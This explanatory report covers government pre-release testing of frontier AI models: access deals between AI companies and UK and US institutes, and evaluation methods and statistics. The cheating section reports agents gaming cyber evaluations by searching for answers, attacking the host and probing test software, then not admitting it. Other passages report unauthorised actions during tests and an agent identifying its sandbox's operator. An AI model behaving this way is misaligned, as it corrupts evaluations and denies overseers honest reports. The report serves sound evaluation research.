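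Testers often have very little time. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which is enough to run existing tests but hardly enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Trump's executive order allows at most 30 days, or 21 to 22 business days, so its maximum is close to the European minimum. Longer periods have a drawback for testers as well as for companies in a hurry, because a developer may change the model so much in a month that it releases a different version from the one tested.

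Deeper access also carries more risk for the company. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a tester's list of prompts that defeat the safeguards would be valuable to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. They are less sure that companies have staff with the time and experience to set up these measures.

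### Promises to Britain

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies agreed to work with governments on testing. These public promises did not specify what level of access testers would get, how long they would have, or which models were covered.

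Companies were slow to give governments access to unreleased models. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given the British institute access for pre-release tests, and that Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without such tests. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. One difficulty was that nobody had yet agreed on how a government should test a secret commercial product weeks before its launch. Anthropic let the institute test its next major model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before releasing it that June.

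The access became much deeper over the following year. From May 2025 UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse as a continuing project that was not tied to a single launch. OpenAI provided:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public;
- helpful-only versions of its models;
- its internal rules on what counts as biological misuse;
- the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger;
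- the option of having some safeguards switched off.

Sharing the monitors' reasoning is especially generous because testers can read why a monitor let a dangerous request through, which helps them find the next weakness far faster than if they had to guess.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar change. The company's voluntary work with the two governments began as consultations and grew into a partnership that gave government teams access to its systems at several stages of development. The AI Security Institute wrote that its evaluations had benefited from the in-depth access both companies gave, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public.

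Britain also has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind covers shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, joint publications, and research on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning. Researchers who already work together probably find it easier to arrange a test, but such agreements do not guarantee that UK AISI will see every new model before its launch.

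### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding.

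On 5 May 2026 the center, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A spokesperson told Axios that its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memorandums (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). This gave the center arrangements with five of the leading American developers.

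NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which CAISI can evaluate developers' models before and after release and do related research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce. Testing can take place in classified environments, which lets testers use questions that the company may not see. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

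NIST's announcement does not specify how long testers get with a model, whether a company may withhold a particular model, or what happens if testers find something dangerous shortly before a launch, so readers cannot tell from it how strong the agreements are. *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (Rozen, Shakil and Acharya) reported in June that even the published details had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

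### The White House and Britain's access, autumn 2026

On 12 June, the US government restricted exports of two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. The Commerce Department was concerned that people could get past the models' safeguards. The British government, then under Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. That month it also began deciding which organisations could use AI companies' most advanced cyber models, according to CNBC reporting cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

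On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, to selected American organisations without giving it to UK AISI beforehand. In its announcement Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible", but it did not explain why it had left out the British institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, British officials fear a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

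The Cabinet Office replied, without criticising Anthropic, that UK AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, said Mythos 5.1 was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. If Politico was right about Claude 3, that is true only of the period since mid-2024.

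Politico reported at least part of the reason on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. Both companies had launched new models two days before Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the launches to the request, but neither company confirmed the link.

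| Model | Developer | Release in September | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1st | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3rd | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22nd | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22nd | Reportedly not |

A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said it also wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

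The security reason makes some sense, because if a model can find unknown weaknesses in American networks, the government will want to repair them before more people can use the model. But UK AISI is an unlikely source of attacks, and testers who use a model through the company's own servers do not get a copy that someone could steal from them. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, has said that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, the administration had more to gain from better security at the companies than from denying UK AISI access.

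The British tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is also hard to reconcile with a policy covering every new model. American testers may have finished early enough for the British to test it too, or the White House may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the request resembled Trump's June executive order, which offers the US government exclusive access to covered models before any other trusted partner. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a company may launch a model soon after the Americans finish, so the British may get access too late to influence the safeguards at launch.

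On 11 October, 17 days after Politico revealed the decision, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's account that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately for the reversal. The article also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models Britain could test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

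The 17 days are the time between two newspaper reports, and the restriction may have lasted longer. Butcher writes that Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's instruction. If so, the White House must have given that instruction by 1 September, and the interruption would have lasted about 40 days. After its experience in June, Anthropic may instead have acted on its own judgement of what the administration wanted.

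The administration did not publicly explain the reversal. The Straits Times presented it as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety, and noted that two days earlier Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. British lobbying alone may explain the reversal. The White House has stopped objecting, but it has not publicly promised to let British testers see future models.

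### Legal powers in Europe and proposals in America

The European Union, unlike Britain, can legally require companies to give it access to their models. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to show that it follows the rules, or when the office wants to investigate a serious risk across the Union. The office can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If a company refuses, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the office has used its power to evaluate models yet.

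The AI Office can use Article 92 to check whether a company complied with the Act, but not to inspect every model before launch. The Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so the office probably cannot demand access to a model that a company keeps out of Europe. Mythos 5.1 is an example. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in early September, after months of talks, but still had no access to the newer model. Its wait shows that Europe was still negotiating for access a month after the AI Office's power took effect, though it doesn't prove that the law is weak, because ENISA does not hold that power.

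For testing before release, the EU relies more on its code of practice. Companies that sign it promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code does not define precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose that black-box access could be enough for a minor update and grey-box access for a significant jump in ability. They would reserve white-box access for the largest jumps, or for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result. That seems a reasonable way to define appropriate access, although someone would have to estimate the size of a jump before running the tests that measure it.

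No American law gives the government a right of access to unreleased models, but members of Congress have made three main proposals. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsor or backing | What sets it apart | Status in December 2026 |
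|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | One Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI draft would change access the most. An evaluator working inside a company could watch a model develop over months instead of depending on a version the company chose to send. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and companies would release many new models in that time. Schiff's bill would give the government simpler leverage, because a company that needs approval has a strong reason to answer the testers' questions.

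Some companies also want a federal law. OpenAI has argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can match its expertise and access, and that federal legislation should set up a single national system. A company that operates in 50 states would rather deal with one tester than many. That self-interest does not make OpenAI's argument wrong, but supporting federal testing does not necessarily mean supporting a government power to block its models.

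### Is goodwill enough?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to how much Britain got without a law. UK AISI was testing unreleased models by February 2024, two and a half years before the EU's power took effect. OpenAI let it read the reasoning of its internal monitors, which legislators probably would not have thought to require. A company that resents a legal duty might also supply only what the law demands.

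This is a good argument against replacing cooperation with compulsion, but a weaker one against a legal minimum. Companies gave UK AISI deep access partly because its experts helped them find holes in their safeguards for free. They would still want that help if the law also required them to submit each new model for a basic test.

Critics think a tester that can be shut out is not independent. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. One worry is that testers will soften their findings to keep their access. There is some evidence against this in Britain. In August UK AISI reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, and OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra a few weeks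 later. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, but the White House's policy is a more likely explanation than retaliation. Still, outsiders cannot see any criticism the institute decided not to publish.

Events in the autumn made the other worry, that someone will cut off access, much more concrete. Miles Brundage, who led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that UK AISI had more overall capacity than the American center. If he is right about capacity, a rule that makes UK AISI wait for the American center gives the stronger team access second, and some problems may go unnoticed until after release.

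Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, drew a harsher conclusion. He expects Washington to guard its lead in AI as a security asset, and thinks it may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. In his view, any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The White House's reversal in October, which came within weeks, slightly weakens his case. But his prediction covers the next few years, and Britain still has no guarantee.

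A British law would have done little to secure access in either June or September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would protect UK AISI's access if a company lost interest in cooperating. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so there would have been no sale to block. And an American company will almost certainly obey the US government if it forbids sharing a model that British law requires the company to share.

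The case for a legal right to test is therefore strongest in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Congress could also protect allied testers by writing their access into the same law, so that a White House office could not withdraw it informally. Without that protection, a stronger American testing body could leave Britain worse off, because the administration would need British help less and have more reason to insist on testing models first.

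## How a frontier model is tested, step by step

Once a testing body has access to a model, its staff choose a threat, turn it into tasks and build a secure environment where the model can attempt them. They adjust the set-up to get the best performance they can from the model, then run it many times and grade the attempts. They also read what the model did and calculate how much chance could have affected the scores. Finally, they report to the developer.

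The British and American institutes' test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 is a useful example because they published their method in detail. o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested a version of it before release in three areas: biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and they helped each other with methods and interpretation. They also compared o1 with four public models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a new model does no better than one that people have used for months without disaster, releasing it probably adds little danger.

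o1's scores are long out of date, but testers still follow most of the same steps.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

Testers begin with an account of how someone could do harm. Suppose they worry that a criminal who can program but has never hacked anything might steal a small company's files. The criminal would have to find a weakness in the company's network, break in, reach the computer that holds the files and copy them without setting off an alarm. The testers write tasks for each step and look for any steps the criminal could manage only with the model's help.

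*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out this reasoning for cyberattacks. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template starts with risk models, which describe routes to harm. It uses them to derive *proxy tasks*, which stand in for harmful acts that testers can't let a model carry out, such as attacking a real hospital. It then connects these tasks to the test settings and the results.

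A proxy can overstate or understate a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a practice computer might fail against a network that people are defending, and a model that fails a puzzle may have lacked a tool that a real criminal would have. NIST warns that claims about an AI system's abilities often don't match what the test measured. For example, a high score on a set of maths problems does not necessarily mean a model is good at mathematical reasoning.

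UK AISI tested o1 on 47 hacking tasks. It took 15 from a public competition and had experts write the other 32 privately. The public tasks came with results from human competitors, which helped the institute judge how hard they were, but a model may have seen their solutions in training, which is less likely with the private tasks. Reviewers rated each task by the skill it required, from level 1 (a technical person with no security experience, such as a software engineer) to level 6 (a well-resourced state). Most tasks were at levels 1 and 2, only two were at level 4, and none were higher. The test could therefore show that o1 was weaker than an expert, but not that a model was as good as a state's hackers.

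US AISI tested hacking skills with Cybench, the public set of 40 puzzles that the Network later used in its joint exercise. The fastest human teams had taken between two minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the puzzle. For biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. For AI development, it set nine engineering problems, such as training a program to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs.

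UK AISI has since built harder tests. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, it had 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It had also added *cyber ranges*, practice networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. Ranges test whether a model can connect the steps of an attack, which separate tasks cannot measure.

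### Building the test in Inspect

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, runs most of these steps. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The *dataset* contains the tasks and any correct answers. The *solver* is the procedure for attempting a task, which can be a single question to the model or an agent with tools. The *scorer* grades the result. The tester also sets the number of attempts and the limits on time, messages or tokens, and can run the same test on another model by changing one setting. Inspect logs each attempt so that people can read it afterwards.

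For a hacking puzzle, the dataset would contain a short instruction and the hidden string of text that the agent has to find, known as the flag. The solver would then repeat the following loop:

1. Inspect sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything the agent has done so far.
2. The model replies with its next command.
3. Inspect runs the command in a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated from other systems, and adds the output to the record.

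The loop ends when the agent submits the right flag or reaches a limit. In US AISI's hacking tests of o1, the limit was 100 messages, and the agent had a command line, Python, a file editor and Ghidra, a tool for analysing programs whose source code is not available.

UK AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, in November 2024 and a toolkit for building sandboxes in August 2025. US AISI had already adapted Cybench and its AI development problems to Inspect for the o1 test. An undetected bug in shared software could distort results in several countries at once.

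A realistic sandbox is hard to build. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite measures to prevent this. The agent had also inferred who one of its human operators was. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so test results may not always reflect how they behave in ordinary use.

### Getting the model to do its best

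The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its replies. If the testers had ignored this, they would have recorded failures that had little to do with the model's ability in hacking or biology, and users would have seen better results once OpenAI fixed the problem. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*.

US AISI and UK AISI first ran o1 on a separate set of practice tasks (a development set) and read the results to find problems. They adjusted the prompts and the environment, then ran the full test. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks, made more changes and ran the full test again. Testers keep the practice tasks separate because if they adjusted a prompt until it worked on the test questions, the score would partly reflect those adjustments.

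Elicitation can also mean giving the model better tools or preventing it from ending its attempt too early. o1 did much better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had Python and standard biology software, which a real user would probably have too. In the AI development tests, US AISI's software rejected any submission an agent made before using at least 25 messages or 30 minutes.

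The testers still did not find the limit of what o1 could do. UK AISI tried only one type of agent and did not tailor it to individual tasks. Both institutes had limited time with the model and expected users to discover better techniques after release. To address this problem, UK AISI offered a bounty for new tests and agent designs in November 2024 and published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025.

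In 2026, the AI Security Institute changed the test conditions on its cyber ranges by giving agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. These conditions produce a better estimate of what a model can do, but they make containment more important.

### How much computing should a model get?

Another part of elicitation is *test-time compute*, the amount of computing a model may use while working on a task. With more of it, an agent can reason for longer, try another approach and recover from mistakes. In the o1 test, US AISI counted how many hacking puzzles each model had solved after a given number of messages. The other models' totals levelled off noticeably, while o1 kept solving more puzzles as it approached the 100-message limit.

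UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the token limits on newer agents changes how fast AI appears to be progressing. Earlier work with the security company Irregular had also led it to conclude that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyberspace. The Network found almost no such effect in its 2025 exercise, but it used older models.

The limit on how long a model can work on a task affects how much progress a test shows. In an invented example, an old model solves 20 of 50 tasks however long it has, while a new one solves 25 with a low limit and 35 with a high one. A tester using the low limit would report an improvement of five tasks, and one using the high limit would report 15. Both would have measured correctly, but the first would have missed most of the improvement.

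No single limit is right for every purpose, because a teenager and an intelligence agency have very different budgets. The o1 testers spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, and they warned that this could understate the model's abilities. Publishing scores at several limits is probably best, although it makes testing more expensive. UK AISI's free tool optstop can save some of the cost by continuing a test where the result is still uncertain and stopping where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

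### Ten attempts instead of one

Because a model's answers vary, testers repeat each task and often report two numbers. *Pass@1* is the average success rate of a single attempt, and *Pass@10* is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts.

If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts will all fail with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one will succeed about 65% of the time. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that failing once does not make failing again more likely.

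The calculation works for a single task but can be very inaccurate when applied to an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves one of ten tasks and never solves the other nine. Its Pass@1 and Pass@10 are both 10%, because more attempts don't help with the nine tasks it can't do.

o1's results on Cybench were much closer to this second case. Its Pass@1 was 34.5%. If it had had that chance on every puzzle, it would have solved over 98% of them in ten attempts, but it solved 45%. It usually solved the easier puzzles and failed most of the hard ones every time.

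Pass@10 is a useful measure of danger when an attacker can easily check whether an attempt worked. A hacker knows at once whether they have got into a computer and can discard nine failures. Someone following a faulty laboratory procedure might waste weeks before discovering the mistake, so the reliability of a single answer matters more there. Big differences in reliability also don't show up in Pass@10. o1 solved three puzzles that none of the comparison models solved. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the third in only one, but all three count equally towards Pass@10.

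### Grading the attempts

Hacking puzzles are popular with testers partly because they are easy to grade. A computer can check whether the agent submitted the right flag.

Multiple-choice questions are just as easy to mark, but a model can do well on them by ruling out bad options. US AISI rewrote 200 of its biology questions so that models had to produce the answers themselves. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the choices had been helping. The new format also counted near misses as wrong. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one. For example, it gave the length of a piece of DNA as 380 units instead of 379. Whether such an error matters depends on what the person in the laboratory is trying to do.

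Other tasks have no single right answer. On the AI development problems, US AISI scored each solution on a scale from 0% for a simple starting solution to 100% for the best human one. Testers often use a second model, called an *autograder*, to judge long written answers and agents' behaviour. It can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes.

A modest bias in an autograder can distort results. Suppose the grader recognises every success but also passes 10% of failures. A model that really succeeds on 20% of tasks will score 28%, because the grader adds a tenth of the other 80%. One that really succeeds on 60% will score 64%. Both models look better than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36. Running more tasks won't help, because the grader will still pass 10% of failures.

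Human graders who check an autograder should preferably not see its verdicts first. In the Network's joint test of agents, Seah and colleagues let the human annotators refer to the autograders' assessments. People tend to be influenced by an answer they have already seen, so the true disagreement between the annotators and the autograders may have been higher than measured. UK AISI has published a statistical method that estimates how reliable an autograder is while also answering the main question of the test.

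### Reading the transcripts

A score does not show why an agent failed, so cyber specialists from US AISI, the NSA and CISA read transcripts of hacking attempts by o1 and the comparison models. They commented on how realistic the puzzles were and on the models' strengths and weaknesses in real attacks.

Evaluators cannot read every line of thousands of long transcripts, so UK AISI has released two free tools. Inspect Scout is for analysing transcripts, and Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely. Transect also helps them check their interpretation against the transcript. This matters because a wrong summary could mislead them as much as a wrong score.

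Testers also find cheating in transcripts. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported unprompted attempts to cheat in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. The institute defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. Some agents searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked the computer they were running on or probed the test software for the answer.

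The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training have a large influence. To measure how often models cheated, it had another model read each agent's full record of reasoning and actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, the institute treats the measured rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable as long as the monitor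 misses more cases than it wrongly flags.

Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Testers must also decide how to score an attempt in which the model cheated. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks but cheats on five of those 30. If the testers count the five as failures, the agent scores 25 out of 50, or 50%. If they drop the five, it scores 25 out of 45, or 56%. Neither method is obviously right, because the agent might have solved some of the five honestly. The testers could rerun those tasks with the loophole closed, but they may not have time before a launch.

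UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results, but reviewers can't know how many cases they missed. The review slows testing. Cheating can invalidate results, and according to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How much of a score is chance?

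If a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, its success rate is 60%. The *standard error* measures how much that rate would typically vary if the testers drew a new set of 50 similar tasks. When each task is scored as a success or failure, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points. Roughly 95% of the time, the true rate will be within two standard errors of the measured rate.

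| Model | Tasks solved | Success rate | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 of 50 | 60% | 6.9 points | 46–74% |
| Second | 34 of 50 | 68% | 6.6 points | 55–81% |

The second model has the higher score, but the testers can't confidently rank it above the first. The 8-point difference has a standard error of √(6.9² + 6.6²), or about 9.6 points. Two equally good models would differ by 8 points or more about 40% of the time. The testers would need nearly 300 tasks for an 8-point difference to equal two standard errors.

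These calculations assume that the tasks are a random sample of the kind of task the testers care about, that success on one doesn't affect success on another, and that each model attempted its own sample. In practice, testers choose tasks by hand, and several may depend on the same skill. They also usually give both models the same tasks, so neither can get an easier set and the comparison is more precise.

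o1 and Cybench show how much this helps. o1 solved 18 of the 40 puzzles and the best comparison model solved 14. According to US AISI and UK AISI, o1 solved every puzzle that any of the other models did, so the two models differed on just four puzzles, all in o1's favour. If the models had been equally good, each of the four would have been like the toss of a coin, and all four would have gone the same way one time in eight. This is better evidence than the two separate scores provide, but it is still weak.

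Repeating a task gives a better estimate of how a model does on that task, but little information about how it would do on new ones. o1 made ten attempts at each of the 40 puzzles in Cybench. Treating these as 400 independent tasks would have given its Pass@1 score a standard error of about 2.4 points. US AISI correctly calculated the standard error from the 40 puzzles and got 7.1 points.

NIST AI 800-3, a 2026 NIST paper on statistics, centers on this distinction. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it separates *benchmark accuracy*, the score on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the expected score on similar questions. It highlights generalized linear mixed models, which can separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the AI model. Evaluators who specify these statistical models correctly can measure uncertainty more precisely than with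 simple averages. UK AISI's HiBayES software does similar analysis for tests with several layers, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects.

The simple formula for the standard error fails when a model solves no tasks. With 0 successes in 50 tasks, it gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model could never succeed. But a model with a true success rate of 6% would fail all 50 tasks about 5% of the time. A tester who reports "no successes" on a dangerous ability should therefore also report how many tasks the model attempted.

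None of these calculations accounts for errors from poor elicitation, biased graders or badly chosen tasks. The o1 testers warned that their error bars did not include how much the results might change with a different agent design. This uncertainty may well be larger than the statistical uncertainty, and nobody can calculate it from the scores alone.

### Reporting to the developer

The two institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1. At this stage a developer needs more than a score, because transcripts can help it find out why a model succeeded at something dangerous. But testers have good reason to keep their private tasks secret, since a company could train its next model on them, even by accident.

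In the public report, the institutes warned that OpenAI had not yet added all the safeguards it planned for release, and that a later version of the model might perform differently. They had tested only some of the relevant abilities, and they told readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether o1 was safe or ready for release. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology results.

The report also contains an error that shows why testers should publish the number of tasks as well as percentages. The summary gives o1's Pass@10 on UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks as 46%, equal to the best comparison model, but the detailed results give 36%. The institute had 13 tasks at that level. Six successes would be 46%, but 36% is impossible because four would be 31% and five would be 38%. Someone probably copied the 36% by mistake from o1's score on the apprentice tasks that involved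 finding weaknesses, which was also 36%.

Standards for reports are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". NIST published a draft guide to these practices, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March 2026.

### Uplift studies

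Automated tests measure what a model can do by itself, but governments also want to know how much it would help a person. After the o1 test, US AISI was still uncertain what the model's biology scores meant for real-world risk. It suggested studies in which people do practical laboratory tasks with and without AI.

An uplift study compares people who have AI with a "status quo", according to the Network's July guide (also online as Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). As in a medical trial, researchers assign volunteers to two groups at random. Both groups do the same task, such as a harmless laboratory procedure that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Both can use the internet, but the control group can't use the model. Graders who don't know which group a person was in then mark the results, and the difference between the groups is the uplift.

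Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated. If the control group uses internet search, the comparison shows how much AI helps in total, which a government preparing for attacks needs to know. If the control group uses an older public model, the comparison shows how much the new release adds, which a developer deciding whether to launch probably needs to know.

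Uplift studies need many volunteers. Suppose 100 people work without the model and 20 succeed, while another 100 work with it and 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so the 95% range runs from roughly −2 to +22 points. Even with 200 volunteers, the researchers could not rule out that the model made no difference.

Uplift is even harder to measure on tasks that few people can complete. If a model raised the success rate from 1% to 2%, it would double the number of people who could do the task, which could matter a great deal if the task were part of making a weapon. But researchers would need well over 2,000 volunteers for that difference to reach two standard errors. They can break the task into easier steps and measure uplift on each, but then they have to assume that someone who can do each step could also complete the whole task.

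People in the control group may use AI anyway, especially now that search engines include it. Paid volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker would, and a developer may update the model halfway through the study. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies about the problems they face and the solutions they were developing. These include standard libraries of tasks, which make studies easier to compare, and infrastructure that records model versions, so that researchers know which system each person used.

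Two studies of the same model could reach different conclusions just because they used different volunteers or control groups, so agreed methods would be particularly useful here. NIST is now drafting such methods in SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

Uplift studies probably can't replace automated tests before a launch, because recruiting volunteers and running a laboratory trial can take longer than the few weeks a testing body usually has with a model. They may be more useful for checking the automated tests. If models that score higher on laboratory questions also help people more in the laboratory, testers will have a better reason to trust automated tests of the next model.

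## What the tests have found

UK AISI has probably published more results on frontier models than any other public testing body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. The report does not name the models because the institute wanted to show trends rather than rank companies. A year later, its cyber results are badly out of date, but its biology and chemistry results are still the most detailed the institute has published.

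### Short hacking tasks

UK AISI sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. Apprentice-level tasks suit someone with one to three years in cyber security, and expert-level tasks usually need at least ten years. In late 2023 the best models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. Two years later they succeeded half the time, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could finish any expert-level task.

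By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute gave it five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the limit on the easier levels. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

A model's expert-level score can depend on very few tasks. The institute's full set has 96 tasks, but it uses only 70 of them to compare models over time, and eight of those 70 are at expert level. Solving one more of those eight every time would raise that score by 12.5 percentage points.

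UK AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish alone. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and the institute works out the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was less than ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. The Trends Report estimated that it was doubling about every eight months.

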